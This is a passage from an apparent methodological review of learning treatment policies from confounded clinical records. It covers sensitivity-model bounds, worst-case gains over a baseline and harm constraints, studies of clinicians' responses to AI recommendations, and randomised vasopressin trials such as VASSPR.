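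In theory, the best rule of this kind is at least as good as both actual care and the best ordinary rule, but it is harder to estimate. Stensrud and colleagues analysed resampled data from the same British cohort, using the number of occupied intensive care beds as an instrumental variable, a factor that affects treatment and influences the outcome only through it. Estimated survival at seven days was 86% under actual care, 93% (40 to 100) under the ordinary rule and 97% (77 to 100) under the rule that also used doctors' choices. Both intervals include the figure for actual care, so the data do not show that either rule would help. Levis and colleagues used a different outcome and definition of treatment, but the much wider intervals here give a rough idea of how much precision is lost without the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

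Sometimes the data determine a treatment's effect for patients with one intention but not for the rest. In a trial of vitamin A in 450 Sumatran villages, children in the comparison villages had no access to the supplement. Stensrud and colleagues calculate that the supplement raised survival by 0.32 percentage points among children who would take it when offered. For those who would not, the effect could be anything from a reduction of 33 percentage points to an increase of 0.69. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2025) develop decision rules for cases where the data give only a range for the effect in *Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes*.

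Using intentions in practice also requires clinicians to state them honestly and to form them as they did when the data were collected. Clinicians who know that an algorithm will use their answer may answer differently. A system can avoid this by showing the recommendation for each possible intention, so that clinicians don't have to disclose their own. But if they then override the recommendation, the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

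### Following clinicians first, then the algorithm

Clinicians' intentions are even harder to use when treatment involves a series of decisions. Laurendeau and colleagues note that clinicians have little reason to think through a choice that an algorithm will make for them, and their answers about what they would do may become unreliable after it has repeatedly overruled them. The researchers propose initiation regimes, in which clinicians make the decisions until an algorithm takes over, at a time that can differ between patients. The algorithm uses the clinicians' earlier decisions as information about what the records omit.

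This suits treatments whose records become more informative over time. At first, a doctor may rely on a patient's appearance and informal reports. Later, the database contains the patient's response to treatment and any side effects, so the algorithm is missing less of the relevant information. In theory, the best initiation regime is at least as good as clinicians alone or the algorithm alone, because the options include switching at the start and never switching.

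Finding the best time to switch requires unusual data. For a single decision, ordinary records and a conventional trial from the same population are enough to learn a rule that uses clinicians' intentions. For a series of decisions, Laurendeau and colleagues prove that they are not enough without further assumptions, because neither source includes patients for whom clinicians made the first decisions and chance determined the later ones. They propose a trial in which patients receive ordinary care until researchers randomly select them, at different times, to enter the randomised part. With two yes-or-no decisions and no recorded characteristics, this design needs seven groups instead of the usual four.

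A 1998 trial of anticoagulant dosing had a similar structure by accident. Physicians chose the doses for 79% of patients in the computer group during the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for them to trust it. Blood clotting then stayed closer to its target in the computer group than in the group under standard care. No group followed the computer from the first day, so the trial does not show how much the physicians' early decisions contributed to this result.

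## Guarantees against doing worse than current care

Without a trial or an instrumental variable, an analyst can assume a limit on unmeasured confounding and check whether a new policy would improve on a baseline policy, such as the standard of care, even in the worst case within that limit. If it might not, patients stay on the baseline.

### A limit on the influence of unrecorded factors

The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, expresses the limit as a single number, Γ. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, unrecorded factors may multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most Γ. A Γ of 1 means there is no unmeasured confounding. If clinicians treat 20% of such patients, the overall odds are 0.25. With Γ = 2, one patient's true odds could range from 0.125 to 0.5, a probability between 11% and 33%.

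The limit on the odds gives a range for each patient's weight. Let W be 1 divided by the fitted probability of the treatment that the patient received. W − 1 is then the odds against that treatment. The true odds can differ from the fitted ones by at most a factor of Γ, so the true W lies between

1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W − 1).

For a treated patient in this group, W is 5, and with Γ = 2 the true value lies between 3 and 9. For an untreated patient, W is 1.25 and the range is only 1.125 to 1.5. The importance weight is W times the new policy's probability of the recorded treatment. If the new policy treats half of the group, a treated patient's weight is 2.5, but the true weight could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5, and more records would not narrow this range.

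No finite Γ covers the earlier example in which clinicians treated every patient with an unrecorded trait and nobody else, because the true odds of treatment are infinite for patients with the trait and zero for the rest.

### The best worst-case gain over a baseline

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, used these ranges to choose a policy. A journal version followed in 2021. The analyst names a baseline policy and a value of Γ, and an algorithm then repeats two steps:

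1. For the current candidate policy, find the weights within the allowed ranges that make it look worst against the baseline. The algorithm sorts patients by how strongly their outcomes favour the candidate, then gives the highest allowed weights to those that count against it and the lowest to the rest.
2. Adjust the candidate to improve this worst-case gain.

The baseline's gain over itself is zero for any weights. If no candidate has a worst-case gain above zero, the algorithm returns the baseline.

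Kallus and Zhou prove that the true gain is very likely to be at least the estimated worst-case gain minus a margin proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. The proof requires a large enough Γ, bounded outcomes and a policy class that is not too flexible. It also requires positivity given the unrecorded factors, meaning that no patient was certain to get one treatment for reasons missing from the records.

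They also offer a less cautious version that limits both each patient's departure from the fitted weights and the average departure across patients. This suits cases where clinicians probably relied on private information for only a few patients.

### A test on hormone therapy

Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known case of confounding. Observational data suggested that it reduced coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%, but the Women's Health Initiative stopped the hormone arm of its trial early because heart disease had increased. Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and tested them on 13,594 women in the trial.

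The outcome was partly artificial. It was systolic blood pressure, where lower is better, minus a bonus for treated women to represent relief from menopausal symptoms. The baseline was to treat nobody, and the table gives the gains over it with a bonus of 0.93 mmHg.

| Γ used in learning | Gain in the trial (mmHg) |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | −0.24 |
| 1.11 | −0.25 |
| 1.15 | 0.21 |
| 1.20 | 0.47 |
| 1.25 | 0.13 |
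| 1.35 | −0.08 |
| 7.4 | 0.00 |

Policies that allowed for almost no confounding did harm, and a very large Γ led back to treating nobody. The policies helped only in a narrow range of Γ between these extremes. When the treatment was better, more caution also gave worse results. With a bonus of 1.5 mmHg, the policy learned at Γ = 1.05 gained 0.37, while the one learned at Γ = 1.28 lost 0.09.

These differences are small compared with the accuracy of the test. In the trial, 50.2% of the women received hormones, but the evaluation formula assumes exactly 50%. If systolic pressure averaged about 125 mmHg, this imbalance alone would make treating everyone look about 1 mmHg worse than it was. The experiment is therefore more useful for illustrating how the method behaves than for measuring its benefit.

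### Sharper bounds

Kallus and Zhou's worst case is more pessimistic than the sensitivity model requires. If clinicians treat 20% of patients with given characteristics, the true values of W among those treated must average 5. The 2018 method rescales the weights over the whole treated group, so its worst case can include combinations of weights that don't meet this requirement.

A bound that enforces the requirement is sharp, meaning it is the tightest bound that the data and Γ allow. For Γ = 2, the worst case for treatment gives a W of 9 to the third of treated patients with the lowest outcomes and a W of 3 to the rest, which averages 5. In general, the share with the high value is 1/(1 + Γ), so a formula replaces the search for the worst weights. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) and *Policy Learning under Unobserved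 Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) both build on bounds of this kind.

Both groups also add a correction that cancels the main effect of errors in the fitted models. In Jin and colleagues' analysis, the correction means that those errors need to shrink only slightly faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of patients, instead of 1/√n. For 10,000 patients, these values are 0.1 and 0.01. Analysts can therefore use flexible machine learning to model clinicians' decisions. Hess and colleagues prove that their estimator is efficient, meaning that no comparable estimator has a lower variance in large samples.

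Suppose a vasopressor appears to raise final blood pressure by 6 mmHg, and pressures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg in both treated and untreated patients. The sharp bounds then give these ranges for the true average effect.

| Γ | Possible effect (mmHg) | Best rule relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Treat everyone |
| 1.5 | 2.8 to 9.2 | Treat everyone |
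| 2 | 0.5 to 11.5 | Treat everyone |
| 3 | −2.5 to 14.5 | Keep the baseline |
| 5 | −6.0 to 18.0 | Keep the baseline |

The last column follows a result of Jin and colleagues. If the search can use any policy, the worst-case gain is largest when the policy treats everyone in a group whose whole range is above zero, treats nobody in a group whose whole range is below zero, and keeps the baseline in a group whose range includes zero. In this example, the change is justified up to a Γ of just over 2.1. When Γ is large enough, every group's range includes zero, so the recommendation is no change.

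### How the sharper methods performed

Hess and colleagues simulated patients with one recorded and one unrecorded factor and gave both robust methods the true Γ. The table shows average gains over random treatment.

| True Γ | Better of two methods that ignore confounding | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
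| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The sharp method was slightly worse under mild confounding but much better under strong confounding. When the true Γ was 7, it outperformed a standard method with Γ set anywhere up to 100.

Their medical test used data from the International Stroke Trial, which compared aspirin, heparin, both and neither. To create confounding, they removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleted the pressure readings. The new method achieved the longest time to death, with its best result at Γ = 24. That value is puzzling because, if the four groups were originally equal in size, the deletions could change the odds of any treatment by a factor of only about 3. The good result at 24 therefore probably does not come from describing the confounding correctly, and an analyst without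 trial data could not have known to choose that value.

Hess and colleagues also show that if the estimated worst-case gain over the baseline exceeds an error margin, the new policy is very likely to be better. For Γ = 2, 95% confidence and 10,000 patients, this margin is at least 0.95 on an outcome scale from −1 to 1, even before adding an allowance for the flexibility of the policy class. Actual errors should be much smaller, but the guarantee cannot be used to confirm a modest improvement in a hospital dataset of ordinary size.

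Jin and colleagues tested their approach on simulated data and two social programmes, but not on medical records. In the simulation, the true Γ was 4.5, and a method that ignored confounding treated 95% of people. The policy with the best worst-case gain had its highest true value when Γ was set to about 2.7. Guarding against the full amount of confounding reduced the benefit somewhat, because the actual confounding was not the worst possible.

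The first application concerned a job training programme with 9,223 applicants. Eligibility was random, but about 23% of applicants did not follow their assignment. The policy that ignored confounding assigned training to nearly everyone, while the policy with the best worst-case gain assigned it to almost nobody once Γ reached 1.5. The second application concerned Head Start, an American preschool programme for children from low-income families. The policy that ignored confounding assigned no children to Head Start. At Γ = 3.6, the robust policy assigned a disadvantaged group to Head Start and left most children without preschool. The records are not enough to determine whether those children would have done better.

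### A fixed rule or clinicians' actual decisions

A guarantee against doing worse than a baseline policy is only as useful as that baseline. Kallus and Zhou require the baseline to be a fixed policy based on recorded characteristics, such as treating nobody or following a guideline. An analyst could also use the fitted behavioural policy, but in the earlier example of 100 patients, a policy guaranteed only to do no worse than the fitted one could still leave patients 5 points worse off than they are now.

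Jin and colleagues describe an alternative for programmes that people choose to enter. For each kind of person, the policy can require treatment, forbid it or let people choose as they do now. Estimating the average outcome of the last option needs no assumption about confounding, because it is the observed average. In one version, the policy requires treatment only if the people who now go without it would benefit even in the worst case. It forbids treatment only if those who now receive it would do better without it even in the most favourable case for treatment. The same calculation would work for a hospital, where clinicians make the choices.

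To compare a new policy with the baseline, Hess and colleagues subtract the baseline's highest possible value from the new policy's lowest possible value. If the result is positive and Γ is large enough, the improvement is real, but this test is strict. In the vasopressor example with Γ = 2, if clinicians treat 20% of patients, a baseline of treating nobody would appear up to 2.2 mmHg worse than itself. Jin and colleagues bound the difference directly, so the difference between the baseline and itself is zero.

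The choice of baseline also does not affect which policy Hess and colleagues' method selects, because it picks the one with the best worst-case value. Suppose treated patients average 64 mmHg and untreated ones 58. At Γ = 3, the worst-case averages are 57.2 if everyone gets the drug and 56.3 if nobody does, so the method treats everyone. But the effect of treating everyone instead of nobody could be as low as −2.5 mmHg, so a rule that protects a baseline of treating nobody would not make that change.

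Guerdan and colleagues compare a policy with people's actual decisions. Uncertainty about patients whom neither selects cancels out, which can narrow the regret interval, the possible range of the difference in performance. The interval can use the marginal sensitivity model or other assumptions, such as an instrumental variable. However, the cancellation does not narrow the interval for positive predictive value, the share of selected patients who were correct choices. In small simulated samples, the wider traditional interval also contained the true difference more often.

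Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to about 48,000 synthetic records based on a programme for patients with complex health needs. Physicians had used an algorithm's risk score to help decide whom to enrol. The proposed policy would use the algorithm alone and enrol patients whose predicted cost exceeded a threshold. Of the patients turned away, a smaller share were turned away correctly under the algorithm alone than under the physicians' decisions. The regret interval excluded zero for every group except White patients under 65. When they bounded each policy separately, only the intervals for patients aged 65 and over excluded zero. They do not consider this assessment conclusive, because the records are synthetic and the analysis is narrow.

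### Who chooses Γ

Γ cannot be estimated from the records. Jin and colleagues leave policymakers to choose it based on their beliefs about the confounding, and call the choice an unresolved issue. To help choose Γ, analysts usually remove each recorded characteristic from the treatment model in turn and see how much the fitted odds of treatment change. An expert in the field then judges whether an unrecorded factor could matter as much.

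This procedure leaves a lot of room for judgement. In the hormone data, most deletions changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, but age mattered more. Kallus and Zhou were therefore willing to use a Γ of about 1.2 if no missing factor was as informative as age. For Head Start, Jin and colleagues took the 95th percentile of the changes for each characteristic and then used the largest result, which was 3.6 for family income, compared with 1.5 for gender. Using a typical characteristic instead of the most influential one would have allowed for much less confounding.

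An instrumental variable can provide another benchmark for choosing Γ. In the job training study, random eligibility served as the instrument and gave separate bounds on the effect of training. Jin and colleagues raised Γ until their own lower bounds were no higher than the instrument-based ones for 80% of the sample. For the policy with the best worst-case gain, this happened at Γ = 2.5, where the policy assigns almost nobody to training.

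For the vasopressor problem, a hospital could get more specific information by asking clinicians how often they would give the drug to otherwise similar patients with each diagnosis. In the earlier invented example, clinicians gave it to 40% of septic patients and 10% of bleeding ones, or 25% overall. The odds of treatment were 0.67 for sepsis, 0.11 for bleeding and 0.33 overall. The missing diagnosis therefore doubles the odds for one group and divides them by three for the other, so Γ would have to be at least 3. The hospital could do the same calculation with its clinicians' answers.

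Kallus and Zhou also suggest learning a policy at each of several values of Γ and plotting its worst-case result under all the others. In the hormone data, a policy learned at 1.14 remained safe up to about 1.2 and lost little if confounding was weaker. Someone who wants a change adopted has an incentive to choose a small Γ, so it would be sensible to set the plausible range before anyone sees the recommended policies.

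### Limiting harm to individuals

A policy can improve the average outcome and still harm some patients. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints*, Chaoge, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare a treatment that helps 70% of patients and harms 20% with one that helps 40% and harms nobody. The first has the better average outcome in their example, but they argue that the second is preferable when the stakes are high.

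Their method maximises the average reward subject to a limit on harm. The limit can apply to the share of all patients who get the treatment and do worse than they would have without it, or to the average amount they lose. Both depend on each patient's outcomes with and without treatment, which nobody observes together, even in a randomised trial. Chaoge and colleagues therefore assume that one hidden trait, with a normal distribution, determines how far a patient falls above or below the average under either option. The share harmed by treating everyone in a group is then

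Φ((average without treatment − average with treatment) / |difference in standard deviations|),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.

Suppose final blood pressure averages 64 mmHg with the drug and 58 without it, with standard deviations of 12 and 8. The formula gives Φ(−6/4), so the drug harms about 7% of patients. If each patient's two outcomes were unrelated, the same averages and standard deviations would imply 34%. The data fit both figures equally well, so the reported harm depends largely on the assumption.

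In tests with simulated outcomes, the constraint reduced harm but did not keep it within the limit. In a dataset on home visits to young children, an unconstrained policy harmed 13.8% of the sample. A 3% limit reduced this to 5.0% and lowered the total reward by about 6%. In a dataset on twins with skewed random variation, the same limit reduced the share harmed from 8.7% to 7.5%. Harm can exceed the limit because the limit applies to estimated harm, which can be lower than the actual harm.

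The method also assumes no unmeasured confounding. It counts harm relative to no treatment rather than current care, so a policy that withdrew a useful drug from patients who now receive it would have a harm rate of zero.

### Combining guarantees with the penalties

The approaches limit different things, and each can miss a problem that another would expose.

| Approach | What the analyst supplies | What it limits | What it can miss |
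|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Penalty weight γ | Average change in treatment probabilities | Large changes for a few patients; confounding |
| Relative sparsity | Penalty weight λ, or a minimum value | Changes to the rule's coefficients | Changes in care for many patients; confounding |
| Worst-case gain | Γ and a baseline | Average loss against the baseline | Harm to individuals; distance from practice |
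| Regret interval | A finished policy and an assumption about confounding | Uncertainty about the difference from actual decisions | Reasons for the difference |
| Harm constraint | A limit on harm and a model of paired outcomes | Estimated harm from giving treatment | Harm from withholding it; confounding |

A policy with a good worst-case gain can differ greatly from current practice. In the vasopressor example with Γ = 2, the best rule treats everyone, while clinicians treat 20%. A KL penalty would reduce this difference.

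Weisenthal and colleagues' relative sparsity methods assume no unmeasured confounding, and the robust methods described here do not penalise differences from clinicians' coefficients. Kallus and Zhou mention that analysts could adapt their approach to sparse linear rules, but those set most coefficients to zero, not to b. A combined objective could be

(worst-case gain of β over the behavioural policy) − λ × Σ |β_k − b_k|.

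Both terms are zero when β = b, so the search would still return the behavioural policy when the data could not support a change. But the guarantee would apply to the fitted policy, not to clinicians' actual decisions.

A simpler option is to learn the policy with relative sparsity as usual, then find the Γ at which its worst-case gain falls to zero. Suppose a new rule raises average blood pressure by 2.4 mmHg, close to the estimate in the single-decision vasopressor analysis. It could do this by treating an extra 24% of patients with an apparent effect of 10 mmHg, or an extra 48% with an apparent effect of 5 mmHg. If pressures have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the gain disappears at a Γ of about 3.7 in the first case and 1.9 in the second. If this Γ were reported next to the changed coefficient, clinicians could see how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to undo the benefit.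 These bounds cover only one decision per patient, so they would have to be extended for the analysis with two vasopressor decisions.

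## Studies with clinicians and randomised trials

Weisenthal and colleagues expect clinicians to understand and adopt a small, sparse change to the standard of care more readily than a policy that differs from it in many ways, but they have not tested this with clinicians in either of their papers on relative sparsity. Experiments with other kinds of treatment recommendation provide some indirect evidence. Finding out whether such changes improve outcomes takes randomised trials.

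### The argument from mental effort

Clinicians who know current practice need only a list of the ways a new policy differs from it. Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, call such a list a contrastive explanation and argue that it takes less mental effort to follow than a full description. Because the list gets longer as the policies differ in more ways, they search for a better policy whose differences from the current one fit into a short explanation. They take the claim about mental effort from earlier research and do not test it.

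Relative sparsity shortens the list by changing few coefficients. Yao and colleagues instead limit how often the policy takes a different action. Their method begins by finding diverging states, meaning patient conditions in which both of the following hold:

- the policies' most likely actions differ, or the probabilities of those actions differ by more than a set amount;
- the most likely next conditions differ, or their probabilities differ by more than a set amount.

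The requirement about next conditions excludes differences between the policies that don't affect the patient's condition. If the policies choose two nearly identical salt solutions and the patient would end up in the same condition with either, a clinician does not need to know about the difference.

The old and new policies may differ in too many states to list, so the method groups these states. It labels each one with the old and new actions, then trains a simple rule-based classifier to predict the label from the patient's condition. The classifier's rules describe the groups. For a vasopressor policy, one rule might be "if lactate is above 4 and blood pressure is below 55, start the drug instead of waiting". The explanation also covers outcomes the user cares about, even if the reward omits them, and marks each as better, worse or unknown under the new policy.

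To keep the explanation short, Yao and colleagues limit the expected number of times a new policy departs from the current policy's most likely action over a patient's course of treatment. A limit of 0.5 allows an average of one departure for every two patients.

Yao and colleagues report no test of the method with clinicians or other users, and they leave healthcare to future work. They tried it on a toy problem with 11 states and on a simulated navigation task. In the navigation task, the best policy without a budget changed the direction of travel in three regions. It collected more reward than the current policy but spent less time in the area where the user wanted to stay. With a budget of 2, the method found a policy that collected less reward but stayed there longer, which some users might prefer.

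### Few coefficients or few situations

A change confined to a few situations is probably easier to apply at the bedside than a changed coefficient. A clinician can check whether a patient has high lactate and low blood pressure, and everyone else's care stays the same. A changed coefficient is easy to state but hard to apply without a computer, and it alters the probability of treatment for nearly every patient. Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy is an example from real records of a change confined to a few situations, because it opposed the majority of clinicians in only two of 60 patient states.

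However, the budget is an imperfect measure of how much a clinician has to remember. Fifty different changes that each affect 1% of patients once count as only 0.5 in total, while a single change that affects every patient at six decisions counts as 6, although it is much easier to explain.

The budget also does not account for disagreement among clinicians. Suppose they treat 45% of a group, so their most likely action is to withhold the drug. A policy that never treats the group uses none of the budget, but it takes the drug away from 45% of those patients. A KL penalty would count this change, and KL(old, new) would rule it out. Yao and colleagues focus on the most likely action because, they argue, real policies are often nearly deterministic. That is doubtful in intensive care, given how much physicians differed in their use of steroids in the study by Soni and colleagues.

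### How clinicians respond to recommendations

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to make decisions about real sepsis cases with the help of an AI system. Some ignored the system and some trusted it, but many followed part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed the rest, which the researchers call negotiation. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the system. A policy that differs from practice in one respect might suit clinicians who work this way, since they would have less to negotiate, but the researchers did not test that.

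*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), a larger experiment by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, measured how much recommendations changed the doses doctors prescribed. Each of 86 intensive care doctors prescribed two drugs for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctor saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple account of which patient characteristics mattered most. The AI suggestions shifted prescriptions significantly, while the other doctors' doses did not. Adding the explanation had no further effect. How useful doctors said they found the explanations was also unrelated to how much the explanations influenced them.

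These results offer little support for the idea that clinicians adopt a suggestion because it resembles usual practice. Seeing their peers' doses was the most direct reminder of usual practice, and it influenced them less than the AI's suggestions did. But the experiment did not compare AI suggestions close to usual care with more distant ones, so closeness may still matter.

Clinicians' acceptance of a recommendation is desirable only when the recommendation is right, and a simple explanation can make a wrong one more persuasive. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients and compared their choices with an expert consensus. Recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy overall. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a brief,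 easily understood explanation, clinicians chose less accurately than without a recommendation. This is a serious concern for relative sparsity, which aims for that kind of explanation.

Doctors can notice that something is wrong with an AI recommendation without using its explanation to find the problem. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), Nagendran and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not pay noticeably more attention to any of the four types of explanation when the recommendation was unsafe.

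None of these experiments compared a policy that changes one coefficient with a policy that changes many. A direct test could show clinicians two policies with the same estimated value and the same average distance from practice, one with a single changed coefficient and the other with nine. Asking clinicians to predict each policy's recommendation for a new patient would measure understanding better than asking whether the explanation was clear. The test would also include changes known to be harmful. If a sparse explanation raised acceptance of good changes from 80% to 90% but of harmful ones from 40% to 70%, it would have made clinicians worse at telling the two apart.

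### A simple rule that clinicians often did not follow

Clinicians may not follow even a rule with a single threshold. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined one hospital's protocol, which called for adding vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 μg/kg/min and not before. Clinicians adhered to it in 98 of 155 patients (63.2%).

That figure includes many patients for whom following the protocol meant doing nothing. The published percentages imply this breakdown:

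| Situation | Patients | Followed the protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the threshold, no vasopressin | 63 | Yes |
| Reached the threshold, received vasopressin | 35 | Yes |
| Reached the threshold, no vasopressin | 38 | No |
| Received vasopressin before the threshold | 19 | No |

Of the 73 patients who reached the threshold and were not already on vasopressin, only 35 (48%) received it. The protocol was easy to understand, so the clinicians must have departed from it for other reasons, such as doubts about the drug, concern about a particular patient, or not noticing that the dose had crossed the threshold.

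Mortality in hospital was 30.6% when clinicians followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. This difference does not show that the protocol saved lives, because nearly two thirds of the patients treated according to it never needed much norepinephrine and so were probably less ill. After adjustment for recorded severity and several other factors, not following the protocol was still associated with higher odds of death (odds ratio 2.27, 95% interval 1.08 to 4.85). De Nadal warns that unrecorded differences and the timing of treatment could explain the association. The same doubts apply to the lower mortality among patients whose care agreed with the learned OVISS rule.

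### VASSPR: a trial of one changed number

The Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial (VASSPR) was a randomised trial of when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of two starting thresholds, 0.1 and 0.4 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine equivalent. This unit converts the doses of other vasopressors into the norepinephrine dose of similar strength. For a patient weighing 80 kg, the thresholds are 8 and 32 μg per minute. Both were within the range of usual care, so the trial compared two existing practices that differed only in the starting threshold.

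The trial took place in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, ranging from a 25-bed community hospital to a 472-bed teaching hospital. It randomised hospitals rather than patients. Each hospital started with a randomly assigned threshold and switched every month. Each hospital therefore served as its own comparison, and the frequent switching reduced the influence of seasons and gradual changes in care. Patients kept the threshold in force when they entered the trial, even after their hospital switched.

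The trial included every adult who received a vasopressor for septic shock. The researchers analysed patients by their assigned threshold, whether or not their clinicians used it. This intention-to-treat analysis preserves the benefit of randomisation, because sicker patients stay in their assigned group even if their clinicians depart from the threshold.

To get clinicians to follow even this simple rule, Peltan and colleagues added a vasopressin order to the hospitals' standard order sets for septic shock, with the assigned threshold written into it. Once a clinician signed the order, nurses started vasopressin when the dose reached the threshold. If a clinician ordered other vasopressors without vasopressin, a pop-up alert offered to add it, unless the record showed a condition that might make vasopressin riskier. Clinicians could still choose a different threshold or withhold the drug.

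An ethics board waived informed consent, partly because doctors often have to start vasopressors within minutes. It considered the added risk minimal because both thresholds were within usual care, clinicians kept control of treatment, and the researchers used only routinely collected data.

Giving vasopressin earlier in septic shock did not improve outcomes in a trial run and sponsored by Intermountain Health. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports no benefit among 3,959 patients in 13 hospitals. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports no improvement in mortality or other outcomes, and Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reports no gain in survival.

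The trial was large enough to make this result informative. With the planned 2,050 patients, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in 28-day mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, or 5.4 percentage points. With 3,959 patients and the same assumptions, it had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 3.9 points. It could still easily have missed a benefit of one or two points.

### What the trial can tell about a learned rule

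VASSPR weakens the case for starting vasopressin earlier in general, which was the most obvious lesson of OVISS. In a review written before the trial result, Hiroto and colleagues had also cited a meta-analysis in which starting within six hours of the onset of shock was associated with more stable blood pressure and a shorter hospital stay. These outcomes differ from survival, and VASSPR set its thresholds by dose rather than by time.

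Agreement with the OVISS rule was associated with an odds ratio for death of 0.81. Peltan and colleagues assumed that about 70% of patients would reach the lower threshold and that 40% of those would die under the later start. If the lower threshold caused the same reduction in these patients' odds of death, their mortality would fall to about 35%, and overall mortality would fall by about 3.5 percentage points. VASSPR would have had roughly a 70% chance of detecting this, so its result is evidence against a benefit of that size but does not rule it out.

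The trial did not test the OVISS rule, which uses several patient characteristics and started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose between the two thresholds. Even if starting early has no effect on average, a rule can help by selecting the patients who benefit from it. Suppose an early start lowers mortality by 4 points in half of patients and raises it by 4 points in the rest. The two thresholds would give the same average mortality, but a rule that started vasopressin early only in the patients who benefit would lower it by 2 points compared with either threshold.

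The trial's data could help to evaluate a rule that chooses a threshold from a patient's condition at entry. Peltan and colleagues plan to share anonymised records. The trial assigned thresholds at random, each with probability one half, so no unrecorded factor could have influenced the assignment. An analyst could keep the roughly 1,980 patients whose assigned threshold matched the rule's choice and give each a weight of 2.

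Even so, small benefits would be hard to detect. If the rule chose an early start for a third of patients, about 660 of those patients would have been randomised to each threshold, and the 95% interval for the difference in mortality between the two groups would extend about 5 percentage points either way. This approach also cannot directly evaluate OVISS's hourly decisions, because each patient in VASSPR was randomised to a threshold only once.

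### Trials of learned policies

Some trials of learned treatment policies limit departures from usual care, in different ways. Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, randomised 278 patients with chronic back pain to standard telephone therapy, with a 45-minute call every week, or to a version directed by reinforcement learning. Each week, the learned policy chose a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a message recorded by the therapist. Three months later, patients in the reinforcement learning group were no more disabled than those in standard therapy, and their treatment had used less than half as much therapist time.

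This policy could only choose how to deliver a therapy that was already in use, so a poor choice carried little risk. It also learned from patients' responses during the trial rather than from old records. The trial is good evidence that a learned policy can save resources within a safe set of options, but not that a policy learned from confounded records would improve care.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a trial in which 16 patients received insulin doses from a learned policy. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L during treatment. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the policy's effect from any improvement the patients might have had under their usual doctors. Neither of these trials compared a policy kept close to usual care with a less restricted one, so they don't show whether closeness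 itself improves safety or outcomes.

Murray and colleagues compare testing an AI tool in practice to a phase 3 drug trial, and note that most AI tools in critical care, including OVISS, have not been tested this way. This testing can reveal problems that value estimates miss, such as clinicians' aversion to algorithms or a poor fit with how a ward works.

### How to test a sparse change

A sparse change is well suited to a trial because the researchers can state the difference between the two groups precisely. VASSPR provides a template that a hospital could adapt in four steps:

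1. Write down the altered rule and list the kinds of patients for whom the recommendation changes.
2. Randomise patients, or months within each hospital, to the old or new rule.
3. Show prompts in both groups, let clinicians override them, and record their reasons.
4. Compare outcomes by assigned rule, and report how often clinicians followed it.

Both groups need prompts because a prompt can change care whatever its content. If only the new rule came with prompts, the trial could not separate the effect of the rule from that of the prompts.

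A trial can randomise individual patients through the record system instead of switching whole hospitals. *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes such a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, with a planned enrolment of 300. According to Veeva's *early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, clinicians see a prompt to start vasopressin when norepinephrine is at 10 to 20 μg per minute in one group and 20 to 35 in the other. With 300 patients, the pilot could reliably detect only a very large difference in mortality, about 15 percentage points, so it mainly tests whether the method works. A drawback is that the same clinician may see both prompts in one shift and start treating all patients alike.

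Relative sparsity produces a changed coefficient and a probability of treatment, so before such a trial the researchers would have to decide how to turn a probability of, say, 0.57 into a prompt. They would also have to check the policy's recommendations for each patient group against the range of current practice, because a policy with one changed coefficient and a small average KL divergence might still recommend something very unusual for a few patients. VASSPR's ethics board could treat the risk as minimal because both thresholds lay within the range of current practice.

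Letting clinicians override the rule protects patients but makes a real benefit harder to detect. Suppose 70% of patients in the new-rule group receive the treatment it recommends, and 10% of similar patients in the other group would receive it anyway. A benefit of 5 points for each patient whose treatment changes then produces a difference of only 3 points between the groups, and the trial needs nearly three times as many patients as it would if every patient's treatment changed.

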